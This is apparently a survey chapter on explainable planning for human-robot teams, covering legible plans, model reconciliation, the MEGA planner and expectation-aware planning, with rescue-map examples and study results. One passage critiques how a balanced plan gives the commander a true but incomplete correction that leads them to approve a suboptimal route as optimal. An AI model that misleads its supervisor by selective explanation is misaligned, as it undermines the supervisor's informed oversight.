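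The method averages the legibility of a plan over all its steps, subtracts a penalty for length, and selects the plan with the best result. Persiani and Hellström tested it on nine standard planning domains, with ten problems in each and four possible goals per problem. When the method chose from 200 plans, the averages were as follows:

| Length penalty | Legibility (cheapest plan = 1) | Length (cheapest plan = 1) |
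| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.54 | 2.09 |
| 0.01 | 1.16 | 1.36 |
| 0.1 | 1.01 | 1.00 |

Without a penalty for length, the plans were more than twice as long as the shortest ones, and a penalty large enough to prevent this removed almost all the gain in legibility. The trade-off between legibility and length was much better in some domains than in others. With no penalty and a supervisor who saw every action, plans in a campus domain became 32 per cent more legible and only 10 per cent longer. Under the same conditions, plans for stacking blocks became 2.4 times as legible but more than six times as long.

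Some of the longest plans repeated loops of actions that kept raising the legibility score. The calculation assumes that the robot must be pursuing one of the four goals, so it has the same weakness as the office robot's absurd detour to signal "coffee". A real supervisor who saw a robot stack and unstack the same blocks might think it was broken. Persiani and Hellström tested only simulated supervisors, so their results don't show whether people would find these plans more legible.

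A robot that can speak may not need the extra steps. In *Informative Communication of Robot Plans* (2025), the same researchers had a robot describe its plan by naming the actions that best revealed its goal, without changing the plan.

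## How can the planner justify a plan the supervisor did not expect?

A planner can keep its optimal plan and correct the supervisor's beliefs that make it look wrong, instead of conforming to what the supervisor expects. Chakraborti and colleagues call this approach model reconciliation. The planner looks for a small set of corrections after which the supervisor can't think of a better plan.

### What counts as a correction

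Model reconciliation needs the planner's model Mₚ, an estimate of the supervisor's model Mₛ, and a plan π* that is optimal in Mₚ. The first step is to break both models down into single statements, which take six forms:

- The starting state includes fact *f*.
- The goal includes fact *f*.
- Action *a* has precondition *f*.
- Action *a* has add effect *f*.
- Action *a* has delete effect *f*.
- Action *a* costs *c*.

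Each correction either adds to Mₛ one statement that is in Mₚ or removes from Mₛ one statement that is not in Mₚ, so every correction brings the supervisor's model closer to the planner's. Without this rule, a planner could justify its plan with statements that contradict its own model.

If the two models differ in *d* statements, there are 2^*d* possible corrected models, ranging from Mₛ unchanged to a full copy of Mₚ. Chakraborti and colleagues call an explanation complete if the plan is optimal in the corrected model M̂:

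C(π*, M̂) = C*(M̂).

A complete explanation always exists, because correcting every difference between the two models turns the supervisor's model into the planner's, in which the plan is assumed to be optimal.

An explanation has to address the plan the supervisor prefers as well as the one the planner chose. In the rescue example, the commander thinks that the robot's route passes through two walls. The obvious explanation, that both walls have fallen, makes the route possible on the commander's map, at a cost of 6. But the map still shows the route by p1–p8 as open, at a cost of 5, so the robot now seems to be going a needlessly long way.

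### Four kinds of explanation

Chakraborti and colleagues compare several kinds of explanation using the Fetch robot, which must tuck in its arms and crouch before it drives. In their version, tucking in the arms also lowers the robot's body into a crouch. The robot can therefore move a block in four actions: pick it up, tuck, drive and put it down. The supervisor expects the same plan without the tuck, because they are unaware of three facts:

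- Driving requires tucked arms.
- Driving requires a crouch.
- Tucking in the arms also makes the robot crouch.

The simplest explanation lists all the differences between the models. It takes almost no computing and is always complete, but it can be very long. The planner can instead list only the differences that concern actions in the plan. This list can be shorter and is just as easy to compute, but it can fail to correct a false belief about some other action when that belief makes a rival plan look better. It can also include facts the supervisor doesn't need. For Fetch, the list is no shorter, since all three differences concern driving or tucking.

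A minimally complete explanation is the smallest set of corrections to the supervisor's model that makes the plan optimal in that model. For the Fetch robot, the only correction needed is that driving requires tucked arms. The supervisor can then see why the robot tucks its arms, and can no longer think of a shorter plan.

However, a later correction can undo this explanation, even if it is true. Suppose the supervisor reads in the manual that driving also requires a crouch. They still don't know that tucking produces one, so they now expect a five-action plan with a separate crouch and wrongly think the robot's four-action plan will fail.

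A minimally monotonic explanation prevents this. It is the smallest set of corrections that makes the plan optimal and keeps it optimal whatever further differences the supervisor learns about. In the paper's example, the corrections are that driving requires a crouch and that tucking produces one. If the supervisor later learns that driving also requires tucked arms, the plan still makes sense because the tuck meets both requirements. This explanation doesn't contain the minimally complete one, so a planner that starts with the shortest explanation and adds to it later may tell the supervisor more than necessary.

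| Explanation | Makes the plan optimal for the supervisor? | Holds after later corrections? | Corrections needed for Fetch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All differences | Always | Always | 3 |
| Differences in the plan's own actions | Not always | Not always | 3 |
| Minimally complete | Always | Not always | 1 |
| Minimally monotonic | Always | Always | 2 |

There can be more than one minimally monotonic explanation. For Fetch, the planner could instead say that driving requires tucked arms and that tucking produces a crouch. The method treats this pair and the paper's pair as equally good, but a supervisor might not. After hearing the paper's pair, the supervisor could still ask why the robot doesn't crouch instead of tucking, since both plans take four actions and are optimal in the supervisor's model. The tucked-arms pair rules out the crouching plan, because only tucking gives the robot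 tucked arms.

Chakraborti and colleagues point out that a robot explaining several plans in turn may undo an earlier explanation with a later one. This risk grows the longer the supervisor and robot work together. A minimally complete explanation therefore suits a single encounter, but a supervisor who works with the same robot every day needs an explanation that later ones will not undo.

### Finding the three corrections on the rescue map

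The planner finds a minimally complete explanation by searching through possible versions of the supervisor's model. It first checks whether the plan is optimal in the model as it stands. If not, it tries every model with one correction, then every model with two, and so on, until it finds one in which the plan is optimal. The corrections in that model are a smallest explanation, because the search has already ruled out every smaller set.

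The commander's map has three errors that affect the task, so there are eight versions to consider. With the costs used earlier, and assuming that the example's three routes are the only ones, the search proceeds as follows:

| Corrections to the commander's map | Cost of the robot's route | Cost of the best route |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | ∞ | 5 |
| p6–p7 is open | ∞ | 5 |
| p7–p5 is open | ∞ | 5 |
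| p1–p8 is blocked | ∞ | 16 |
| p6–p7 and p7–p5 are open | 6 | 5 |
| p6–p7 is open, p1–p8 is blocked | ∞ | 16 |
| p7–p5 is open, p1–p8 is blocked | ∞ | 16 |
| p6–p7 and p7–p5 are open, p1–p8 is blocked | 6 | 6 |

Opening only one of the two fallen walls makes no difference, because the robot has to pass through both. Blocking p1–p8 alone makes the rubble route the best one on the map. The two costs match only in the last row, so the robot explains that p6–p7 and p7–p5 are open and p1–p8 is blocked, which is the explanation Chakraborti and colleagues report for this example. The commander can tell from the two openings that the robot's route is possible, and from the blockage that their own is not.

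The third correction is necessary because the commander is assumed to notice a difference of one unit. Sreedharan, Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2021) suggest a looser test for people who don't plan perfectly in *Foundations of Explanations as Model Reconciliation*. It accepts a plan whose cost is less than some margin δ above the best cost in the corrected model. If δ is 2, the two openings are enough, since the route's cost of 6 is only 1 above the best cost of 5. But a commander who did notice the difference would still object.

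A real map may have many more errors. With ten, there are 1,024 possible versions of the map, and the search may have to check as many as 176 of them to find a three-part explanation. Each check requires finding the best plan for a different version, which can itself be hard. To save time, the planner first tries corrections that concern either its own plan or the best plan in the version it is checking, and leaves others, such as a locked door in another wing, for later. Chakraborti and colleagues show that this shortcut never misses a minimally complete explanation, because every such explanation must include corrections of the kind tried first.

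The search for a minimally monotonic explanation runs in the opposite direction. It starts with the planner's own model and restores the supervisor's errors, looking for the largest set that can be restored without ever making the plan suboptimal. The explanation consists of the errors outside that set. On the rescue map, restoring any one of the three errors makes the plan suboptimal, so the explanation again has three parts. The planner can therefore skip every larger set that contains one of those errors.

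### Shorter explanations and longer searches

Chakraborti and colleagues measured the savings in three standard planning domains, with four problems in each. They created the supervisor's model by randomly deleting preconditions and effects from the planner's model. The table gives the number of corrections in each kind of explanation and, for the two minimal kinds, the search time in seconds.

| Domain | All differences | Plan's own actions | Minimally complete | Minimally monotonic |
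| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stacking blocks | 10 | 4–8 | 2–3 (12–127 s) | 3–5 (305–1,101 s) |
| Mars rover | 10 | 9–10 | 1–2 (13–105 s) | 1–2 (2,018–3,801 s) |
| Deliveries | 5 | 5 | 4–5 (71–100 s) | 4–5 (9–14 s) |

In the rover problems, one or two corrections justified the plan as well as ten did. In the delivery problems, few corrections could be left out because nearly every difference affected the plan. The backward search therefore finished quickly there, since restoring almost any error left the plan unjustified.

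Search time rose steeply with the number of differences. In one block-stacking problem, it rose from 18 seconds with three differences to 6,850 seconds (almost two hours) with ten. These times come from the computers and planners of 2017, but the number of possible models still doubles with each new difference.

The researchers also tried a faster method that doesn't look for the best plan in every model. It accepts an explanation if three simpler conditions hold:

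- The robot's plan works in the corrected model.
- The plan has become cheaper there, or the expected plan no longer works.
- Every action in the plan supplies something that a later action or the goal needs.

The fast method often gave explanations of the same length as the full search, but it can stop too early. In two of the delivery problems it returned three corrections where the full search needed five. No complete explanation for those problems has fewer than five corrections, so the shorter ones must have left the supervisor with a reason to object. The same thing would happen on the rescue map. Once the commander knows about the two fallen walls, the robot's route works, its cost has dropped from infinity to 6, and each move leads to the next. The fast method would stop there and leave out that p1–p8 is blocked.

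Model reconciliation can also explain why there is no plan. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* applies it when a supervisor thinks a goal can be reached because their model leaves out a constraint. The method examines possible paths to the goal and looks for a small group of constraints that can't all hold at once, but could if any one were dropped. It then updates the supervisor's model with the causes of the failure.

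### How people explain a plan to a teammate

These methods are based on a theory of what a good explanation contains. In 2018 Chakraborti and colleagues tested whether people would explain plans in the same way. Each participant played the robot in a rescue mission and saw an accurate map showing the robot's plan beside a teammate's map, which had some of the rubble in the wrong places. The participant had to convince the teammate that the plan was correct and optimal by marking changes on the teammate's map.

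Twenty-two participants each explained 12 plans. Twelve participants had no further instructions, while the other ten also had to use as little information as they could. The researchers had excluded five more people who misunderstood the task.

In *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, Sreedharan and colleagues report that participants who could say as much as they liked clearly preferred to mark every difference between the maps, while those who had to be brief mostly gave minimally complete explanations. The first result contradicted the researchers' prediction that people would leave out irrelevant details without being asked. They suggest that the maps had so few differences that listing them all took little effort. People can evidently work out a minimal explanation when they need one, but they may not choose to give one otherwise.

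The experiment offers weaker support for the idea that people explain plans by correcting each other's models. Before the task, the researchers showed every participant how to mark changes on a sample map, and they acknowledge that this primed people to explain in that way. Participants could add other kinds of explanation, but a freer task would have better tested whether they would have thought of map corrections themselves.

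### How people judge a plan with an explanation

In the second experiment, 27 people took the commander's side. Each saw 12 maps with a plan drawn on them, knowing that the robot's map might be different, and had to decide whether the plan was optimal or merely workable. They could ask for an explanation, which appeared as changes to their own map. Chakraborti and colleagues turned the task into a game with these scores:

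| Choice | Points |
| --- | --- |
| Judging the plan correctly | +50 |
| Judging the plan incorrectly | −20 |
| Asking for an explanation | −5 |
| Skipping the map | 0 |
| Accepting a plan that can't be carried out | −400 |

Participants received $10 and a bonus of up to $10 more, depending on their score. The aim was to make people ask for an explanation only when they were unsure, but each one took only a few points off their score. A correct answer was worth 70 points more than a wrong one, so asking was worthwhile if it raised the chance of being right by just over 7 percentage points. Someone who asked for an explanation of every map and judged every plan correctly would score 540, exactly enough for the top bonus.

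Six of the maps showed the robot's optimal plan. Participants who asked about it received one of three kinds of explanation at random: all differences, a minimally complete explanation, or the differences in the plan's own actions. The researchers had strengthened the last kind to also address one plan the participant might have expected, but on some maps it still did not contain enough information to prove that the robot's plan was the best. The other six maps could show plans closer to what the participant expected.

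Sreedharan and colleagues report that most participants correctly identified whether the plans were valid and optimal. Chakraborti and colleagues charted accuracy for each kind of explanation but gave no percentages in their text. In a survey afterwards, most participants said the explanations were useful and easy to understand.

These results show that people with no training in planning can read a list of map changes and use it to judge a route. They provide much less evidence about whether explanations help a supervisor catch a bad plan. Participants were threatened with a 400-point penalty, but every plan could be carried out, so someone who believed everything the robot said would never have been penalized for it. Neither participants' scores nor their opinions of the robot could therefore reveal misplaced trust.

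The participants were also a narrow group. The researchers emailed students in their department to recruit for the first experiment, and everyone who gave an age in the second was between 19 and 31. A rescue commander would have more experience of collapsed buildings but less time to study a map.

In both experiments, the models differed only in the map. The search algorithm treats all corrections alike, so the kind of difference doesn't affect how it works, but it may matter to people. *Towards understanding user preferences for explanation types* (2019) compared kinds of model difference that earlier work had considered equivalent, and found that people preferred explanations about the effects of actions. In the Fetch example, they might rather hear that tucking makes the robot crouch than that the robot must crouch to drive. The algorithm could account for this by giving each correction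 a weight and looking for the set with the lowest total weight instead of the smallest set, but someone would first have to measure those preferences.

### Comparing the plan with a particular alternative

Besides a list of changes, some participants wanted to see how the plan compared with a particular alternative, including the cost of each. This is reasonable, because model reconciliation leaves the supervisor to make that comparison. After hearing all three corrections, the commander still has to find the remaining routes and add up the moves.

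Sreedharan and colleagues reply that a complete explanation already covers every alternative the supervisor could name, since none of them can cost less than an optimal plan. If the supervisor does name one, π′, the planner can aim for an easier target. It only has to make its own plan work in the corrected model and cost less than that alternative:

C(π*, M̂) < C(π′, M̂).

If the commander asks why the robot isn't taking the rubble route, the robot needs to give only two corrections, because its own route has a cost of 6 once both walls are open, while the rubble route has a cost of 16. If the commander asks about the route by p1–p8 instead, the robot has to give all three corrections.

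The shorter answer may lead to more questions. A commander who has heard only about the fallen walls still believes that p1–p8 is open and may ask about that route next. The explanation then becomes a series of questions and answers, as Sreedharan and colleagues note. This can save time if the supervisor has just one alternative in mind, and it avoids telling them about routes they never considered.

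Neither version of the condition requires the planner to state the costs. The inequality holds whether the cost of the robot's route is lower by one unit or by ten, but the commander may care about the difference. If rescuers will need the corridor later, clearing the rubble now might be worth ten extra units. The commander can judge this only if they know the extra cost, which a list of corrections doesn't include.

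Sreedharan and colleagues suggest that the planner could trace both plans or show an example of a higher-cost one. *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning* goes further by separating the kinds of cost. In that 2020 paper, participants see a robot's proposed route with its estimated travel time, expected collisions and intrusiveness. One group also sees one to three alternatives, depending on how many of these measures the robot could improve when considering each separately. Participants then decide whether the proposed route best fits a preference the researchers gave them. Unlike model reconciliation, these comparisons show what the supervisor would gain and lose by choosing another plan, but they can't help much if the supervisor believes that the robot's route goes through a wall.

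### When the planner's model is wrong

A more serious objection is that every correction moves the supervisor's model towards the planner's, even where the supervisor is right. If the robot has mistaken a shadow for a gap between p6 and p7, the search still returns the same three corrections. They count as a complete explanation because the condition only compares plan costs in the corrected model, without checking that model against the building.

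Sreedharan and colleagues answer that the method doesn't assume the planner's model is correct. If the model is wrong, the supervisor should be able to correct it in a longer dialogue. In the original paper, the supervisor can also dispute an explanation.

This reply makes the claim more modest, but it leaves the hardest part to the dialogue. The search produces corrections only for the commander, not for the robot, and doesn't indicate how reliable each one is. The commander is told that p6–p7 is open in the same way whether the robot has driven through the gap or only glimpsed it from across the room.

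A list of corrections at least gives the commander something specific to check. Instead of judging the whole plan at once, they can ask for a photograph of the gap between p6 and p7. This works only if the robot supplies evidence along with its explanation, and if the commander has time to ask for it and doubts the plan enough to do so.

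## When should the planner conform, and when should it explain?

Conforming to the supervisor's expectations requires extra actions from the planner, while explaining takes time and attention from both of them. Explicable planning only conforms and model reconciliation only explains, so both can miss a plan that is slightly worse than the optimal one but needs much less explanation. In *Balancing Explicability and Explanations for Human-Aware Planning*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati describe MEGA (Multi-model Explanation Generation Algorithm), a planner that considers both the extra actions and the explanation while it is still choosing the plan.

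### Weighing extra actions against corrections

MEGA chooses a plan π and a set of corrections E together. The plan must reach the goal in the planner's model, Mₚ, and it must be optimal in M̂, the supervisor's model after the corrections. Among all the pairs that meet these conditions, MEGA looks for the one with the lowest value of

|E| + α × (C(π, Mₚ) − C*(Mₚ)).

Here |E| is the number of corrections, and the part in brackets is the extra cost of conforming. The designer sets the weight α, which is the number of corrections the planner would make to save one unit of plan cost. If α is 0.5, for example, another correction is worthwhile only if it saves more than 2 units.

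On the rescue map, only two of the eight possible sets of corrections matter. With the costs used earlier, they compare as follows:

| Plan and explanation | Corrections | Extra cost | Objective | At α = 0.1 | At α = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clear the rubble, and explain that p1–p8 is blocked | 1 | 10 | 1 + 10α | 2 | 6 |
| Go through the fallen walls, and explain all three errors | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

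The two options tie when α is 0.2, because two more corrections then count the same as 10 units of plan cost. Below that value the robot clears the rubble, and above it the robot takes the short route. A robot with a weak radio link would need a low α, and one with a nearly flat battery would need a high one. Chakraborti and colleagues demonstrated both choices on a Fetch robot by varying α.

### How MEGA searches

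The search begins with the supervisor's model and makes one correction at a time, like the search for a minimally complete explanation. In each corrected model, MEGA finds the optimal plans, checks whether the planner can carry them out, and calculates the objective. It stops when it reaches a model in which an optimal plan is also optimal for the planner, because the extra cost is then zero and further corrections would only lengthen the explanation. MEGA then returns the best combination of plan and explanation it has found, which may come from a model it examined much earlier.

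On the rescue map, the search finds the rubble route after one correction and stops after all three. It visits the same models whatever the value of α, so the robot needs to search only once. If its radio link improves, the robot can recalculate the objective with a higher α and switch to the other route without planning again.

When α is zero, MEGA returns the plan that needs the shortest explanation. It ignores the plan's cost, even when two plans need equally short explanations. A very small positive α would break such ties in favor of the lower-cost plan.

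At the other extreme, the designer can set α to the total number of differences between the two models. No explanation can contain more corrections than that, so saving one unit of plan cost justifies an explanation of any length. MEGA then returns an optimal plan, as long as every suboptimal plan costs at least one unit more than the optimal one.

With a high α, MEGA can also find a shorter explanation than model reconciliation does. Suppose the robot has two optimal routes, one that takes three corrections to explain and one that takes a single correction. If the planner chooses the first route, model reconciliation must make all three corrections. MEGA compares both routes and chooses the one that is easier to explain.

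### Plans between the two extremes

A balanced plan is suboptimal but needs less explanation than the optimal plan. Chakraborti and colleagues suggest that such plans could help after a software update gives a robot new abilities. The robot could reveal some of these abilities and otherwise behave as before, so its user doesn't have to absorb every change at once.

One of their test problems has a similar mismatch. A bartending robot with two hands can keep a glass in one and a shaker in the other while it works. Its customers believe it needs a free hand to fill a glass or shake a drink, so they expect it to put the glass down before picking up the shaker. When α was low, the robot conformed by taking these extra steps. As α rose, it took fewer of them and explained more.

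In the researchers' map experiment, the optimal plans had an average cost of 5.5 units and needed an average of 2.5 corrections. The balanced plans averaged 8.5 units and one correction, and the expected plans averaged 16 units and needed no corrections.

| Plan | Objective | At α = 0.05 | At α = 0.3 | At α = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expected | 10.5α | **0.53** | 3.15 | 10.5 |
| Balanced | 1 + 3α | 1.15 | **1.9** | 4 |
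| Optimal | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | **2.5** |

The expected plan is best when α is below about 0.13, the balanced plan from there to 0.5, and the optimal plan above 0.5. Switching from the optimal to the balanced plan removes 1.5 corrections but adds 3 units of cost. Removing the last correction adds another 7.5 units, which is worthwhile only if communication is very burdensome. These averages come from different sets of maps, so they illustrate the objective rather than compare three plans for the same map.

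Conforming can leave the commander with a false belief, which the objective does not account for. A commander who hears only that p1–p8 is blocked will conclude that the rubble route is the best available, while the robot knows of a route whose cost is 10 units lower. The correction is true, but it leads the commander to approve a suboptimal plan as optimal. The commander might have preferred to hear two more facts and save the 10 units, but the planner uses α to make that choice without asking.

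### Accepting a plan that still looks slightly odd

MEGA requires the plan to be optimal in the supervisor's corrected model, so it would add a whole correction to remove a difference of one unit. Sreedharan and colleagues describe a more general objective that allows some oddness to remain:

w₁C(π, Mₚ) + w₂C(E) + w₃I(π, M̂).

C(E) measures the effort the explanation takes, which should include both the planner's effort to communicate it and the supervisor's effort to understand it. I(π, M̂) is a penalty for how strange the plan still looks after the corrections. The three weights set how much each term counts.

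Suppose that all three weights are 1, and that the penalty is the difference between the plan's cost and the best cost on the commander's corrected map. If each correction costs 5, the robot's options are:

- Take the fallen-wall route and give all three corrections: 6 + 15 + 0 = 21.
- Take the fallen-wall route and mention only the two openings: 6 + 10 + 1 = 17.
- Take the rubble route and explain the blockage: 16 + 5 + 0 = 21.
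- Take the rubble route without explaining: 16 + 0 + 11 = 27.

The robot should therefore mention only the openings and accept that the commander will think its route is one unit too long. This is the best choice when the penalty for each correction is between 1 and 9 units. If the penalty is below 1, the robot should give all three corrections. Between 9 and 11, it should clear the rubble and explain the blockage, and above 11, it should clear the rubble without saying anything.

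These objectives account for the effort of explaining but not for how much an explanation helps the listener. *Effective Explanations Support Planning Under Uncertainty* (2026) measures that benefit for written directions. People who could see a whole environment wrote directions for someone who could see only part of it. Large language models translated the directions into programs, and the researchers rated each set of directions by how well a simulated traveller performed using its program. They then compared these ratings with people's opinions of the directions and how well people navigated with them. Their theory is that a person giving directions weighs the listener's chance of success against the effort of communicating. A planner could value corrections in a similar way, though a supervisor has to judge a plan rather than follow it.

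### How often people asked for an explanation

Chakraborti and colleagues studied people's reactions to the three kinds of plan in the map game described earlier. They expected people to ask about balanced plans as often as optimal ones, because both look suboptimal on the person's own map. They also expected fewer questions about plans that matched the person's expectations.

Both predictions held. Balanced plans prompted about as many requests as optimal plans, and expected plans prompted far fewer, although people still asked about them almost a third of the time. The same 27 people took part in the model-reconciliation experiment, so these results are not an independent replication of it.

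The comparison also rests on only 54 responses, from the only two maps that had both a balanced and an expected version. Thirteen of these responses were to expected plans and 12 to balanced plans, so "almost a third" means about four requests. With so few responses, a moderate difference between balanced and optimal plans could easily have gone unnoticed. Chakraborti and colleagues gave much larger counts in their 2018 report, including 382 cases that required explanations, but 27 people who each saw 12 maps would have produced only 324 responses.

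The researchers say people asked about expected plans because the game's scoring encouraged caution and because an optimal plan was hard to recognise. People also had a further reason to ask. They had been warned that the robot's map might differ from theirs, so even a plan that looked perfect on their own map might not have been the robot's best. The formal definition of an expected plan doesn't cover this doubt, since it assumes a supervisor who fully trusts their own model.

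People who asked about an expected plan received an empty explanation, because the plan already looked optimal to them without any correction. They could not learn from that explanation that the robot had a better route, even though expected plans cost almost three times as much as optimal ones on average.

When the plan was suboptimal on their map, people also failed to ask for an explanation about 20 to 25 per cent of the time. Chakraborti and colleagues did not find the steady fall in requests during the game that would have suggested growing trust. They think people probably failed to notice that a better route existed. A planner therefore cannot assume that a supervisor who stays silent has checked the plan and agrees with it.

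Participants seemed to fall into two groups, one of which asked for explanations much more readily than the other. The researchers suggest learning a separate value of α for each supervisor. The request rate alone wouldn't be enough to set it, because α depends on how much plan cost a person would accept to avoid hearing one more correction. Someone may ask often out of caution but still want a short answer.

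### The computing time

Like model reconciliation, MEGA has to plan again in every corrected model. To keep this manageable, the researchers tested an approximate version that checks only the first optimal plan it finds in each model. If the planner can't carry out that plan, the approximate version moves on to another model, even if a different optimal plan in the same model would have worked.

This shortcut can lengthen the explanation. Suppose the commander's map showed a second 16-unit route that was in fact impassable. After correcting p1–p8, the planner might find this route before the rubble route and reject the model. It would then look for more corrections even though one was enough.

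Even with the shortcut, computing time rose steeply with the number of differences between the models. The table gives the time in seconds for three Mars rover problems and three bartending problems.

| Problem | 2 differences | 7 differences | 10 differences |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rover 1 | 1.2 | 5.8 | 144 |
| Rover 2 | 1.8 | 126 | 1,062 |
| Rover 3 | 8.4 | 10.5 | 53 |
| Bartender 1 | 18.7 | 164 | 5,576 |
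| Bartender 2 | 2.4 | 58 | 953 |
| Bartender 3 | 45 | 4,184 | 5,062 |

The slowest problem took 93 minutes with ten differences, up from 19 seconds with two. The explanations stayed fairly short, with three to six corrections for ten differences. MEGA does this work before it presents the plan, so it can give the supervisor an explanation immediately on request. But if the supervisor has to approve the plan before execution, everything must still wait for MEGA to finish.

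### Actions that inform the supervisor

MEGA treats explaining and acting as separate activities, but an action can also change what the supervisor believes. Someone who sees a robot open a door learns that the door was unlocked. *Expectation-Aware Planning* (Sreedharan, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2019) treats explanations as actions too, so that one planner can arrange both. The paper calls the result a self-explaining plan, because some of its steps help the supervisor understand the others. *Planning with mental models* (Sreedharan, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2024) presents this method alongside MEGA as another way of making the same trade-off.

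An expectation-aware planning problem ⟨Mₚ, Mₛ⟩ consists of the planner's model and the supervisor's model. A solution ⟨E, π⟩ consists of a set of corrections to the supervisor's model, all of which agree with Mₚ, and a plan that is valid in both Mₚ and the corrected model. The method translates this into an ordinary planning problem in which the planner tracks both the situation and the supervisor's beliefs about it.

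For every fact *f*, the translation adds a second fact, B(*f*), which means that the supervisor believes *f*. It also adds a switch, μ, for every statement on which the models differ. The switch is on while the supervisor's model includes the statement and off while it doesn't. Explanations are actions that turn these switches on or off. The preconditions of each physical action *a* then become

preₚ(*a*) ∪ {B(*f*) : *f* is in both preₚ(*a*) and preₛ(*a*)} ∪ {μ(*f*) → B(*f*) : *f* is in only one of them},

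where preₚ(*a*) and preₛ(*a*) are the action's preconditions in the two models. The action must really be possible, and the supervisor must also believe that it is. The last part means that if the supervisor currently thinks the action requires *f*, they must also believe that *f* is true.

For example, suppose the robot can move only along clear paths, but the supervisor thinks it can push through debris. At first the switch for this precondition is off, so the supervisor accepts a move along any path. If the robot explains that it needs a clear path, the switch turns on, and the supervisor will object to any path they believe is blocked. One explanation can therefore create the need for another, and the planner can account for this before giving the first.

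Finding a valid solution is PSPACE-complete, the same class of difficulty as ordinary planning. *A unifying framework for expectation-aware AI planning* (2019), the researchers' summary of the work for MIT and IBM, describes this as "theoretically no harder" than the original task. The comparison concerns the worst case, so a particular problem may still take much longer when the planner includes the supervisor's beliefs. It also covers only plans that work in both models. To ensure that the supervisor can't think of a better plan, the planner has to run a separate optimality test whenever it reaches the goal.

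The planner can choose when to explain as well as what to explain. The researchers suggest explaining an action before its first use, so that the supervisor doesn't have to reinterpret earlier steps. The planner can also account for limits on communication. For example, a robot may need to reach a spot with a radio signal before it can send a message.

### A door that explains itself

Sreedharan and colleagues illustrate the method with a different rescue map, about which the commander has three false beliefs. The commander thinks fire is blocking a corridor that is actually clear, that another corridor is clear when it is blocked, and that an unlocked door is locked. Most actions cost 10 units, but going through a door costs 20 and clearing rubble costs 50.

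When the penalty for each explanation is 1 unit, the robot explains that the corridor where the commander expects a fire is clear and that a second corridor is blocked, then takes its optimal route through the first. When the penalty is 100 units, the robot takes a longer route through the door, because the detour adds far less to the total penalty than another explanation would. It still explains that the second corridor is blocked, because the commander would otherwise prefer that route, but it doesn't have to mention the door, since the commander sees it open and concludes that it was unlocked.

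The researchers then penalized plans that weren't optimal for the commander instead of forbidding them. The robot took the same route through the door but left out its remaining explanation.

People also seem to rely on such observations. In the experiment where participants explained plans to a teammate, Chakraborti and colleagues noted that an explanation given after the event can leave out facts the teammate would have worked out from watching. Someone who has seen the robot pass through a corridor doesn't need to be told that the corridor was clear.

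This changes the choice on the original rescue map. If the commander can watch the robot go through the two fallen walls, the robot only has to explain that p1–p8 is blocked. The fallen-wall route then needs one correction, the same as the rubble route, and its plan cost is 10 units lower, so MEGA no longer has a reason to clear the rubble.

If a supervisor has to approve a plan before the robot starts, the planner has to explain in words any step that looks impossible, such as passing through a wall or opening a locked door, because the supervisor hasn't yet seen the robot do it. Even after the robot starts, a supervisor who can stop it may do so before it reaches the wall.

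Leaving the supervisor to find out by watching can also cause problems if they have planned around the route they expected. Sreedharan and colleagues describe a warehouse supervisor who is confused when a robot takes a long route to fetch a package, because they don't know that the robot can't use the shorter one. The supervisor may already have made arrangements that depend on the shorter route, and could have changed them in time if the robot had explained its route before leaving.

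*An Epistemic Human-Aware Task Planner which Anticipates Human Beliefs and Decisions* (2024) extends the idea to people who act alongside the robot and may or may not ask questions. In one example, a person goes away to fetch a cube and can't see what the robot does meanwhile. When they return, four situations are possible as far as they know. They need to know whether a box is empty before they can put a cube in it. The robot's plan has a branch for each choice the person might make. In one branch, the robot waits for the person to ask. In another, the person does nothing and the robot tells them the box is empty.

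### Testing the combined planner

Sreedharan and colleagues compared their method with the approximate version of MEGA on 15 problems in each of five standard planning domains. They made ten random changes to the models in three domains and five in the other two (the robot gripper and truck deliveries).

| Domain | Solved by expectation-aware planning | Solved by approximate MEGA |
| --- | --- | --- |
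| Stacking blocks | 13 | 13 |
| Elevators | 15 | 1 |
| Robot gripper | 5 | 6 |
| Truck deliveries | 4 | 2 |
| Satellites | 2 | 0 |

The new method solved 39 of the 75 problems, and approximate MEGA solved 22. More than half of the difference came from the elevator problems, and both methods failed on most of the problems in the last three domains. The two methods solved the same number of block-stacking problems, but the new method took an average of 569 seconds and MEGA took 2,319. These averages are less reliable than the counts, because the paper gives a time limit of 30 minutes (1,800 seconds) but reports an average of 3,600 seconds for MEGA on the satellite problems.

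The comparison measured only computing performance. The researchers relied on earlier experiments for evidence that people understand such plans, but those experiments tested explanations, expected plans and informative movements separately. They did not test whether a supervisor who watches a door open draws the conclusion the plan depends on.

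## How does a supervisor steer the planner towards a preferred plan?

A supervisor can know everything the planner knows and still dislike its plan. Suppose the commander now has a correct map and agrees that the fallen-wall route is the lowest-cost way to get the photograph, at 6. The commander also knows that a medical team will soon need the corridor between p2 and p3, and would rather have the robot clear the rubble on its way, at a cost of 16. The commander has no false belief to correct, and the robot chose the fallen-wall route because nobody told it about the medical team.

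The commander could have put this in the goal at the start, but people often discover what they want by seeing a plan that lacks it. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats planning as a repeated exchange that begins before anyone has fully defined the goals. The planner offers a sample plan and the supervisor asks about it. The answer may lead the supervisor to add a goal or give one up, and the planner then produces a new plan. The exchange ends when the supervisor is satisfied.

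In this approach, the supervisor points out what is missing, so the planner doesn't need an estimate of the supervisor's model. However, the supervisor and planner must share a vocabulary. The commander can ask for a cleared corridor only if the robot's model includes the corridor and an action that clears it.

### Asking for a different plan

A supervisor can start by asking why the planner did one thing and not another, which researchers call a contrastive question. In *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021) showed 15 participants videos of plans in three settings to find out what people ask about plans.

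The participants asked 168 questions, of which 157 were "why" questions. The researchers sorted them as follows:

| Question | Times asked |
| --- | --- |
| Why is action A in the plan? | 75 |
| Why do A at this point and not B? | 35 |
| Why is A not in the plan? | 17 |
| Why does A come before B, or after it? | 10 |
| Why does A happen at this time and not another? | 14 |
| Other questions | 17 |

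They counted all but the last group, or 90 per cent, as contrastive. This figure depends partly on how they read the most common question, "Why is A in the plan?" They took it to mean "Why is A there, as opposed to not being there?", but a person who asks it may have a particular replacement in mind.

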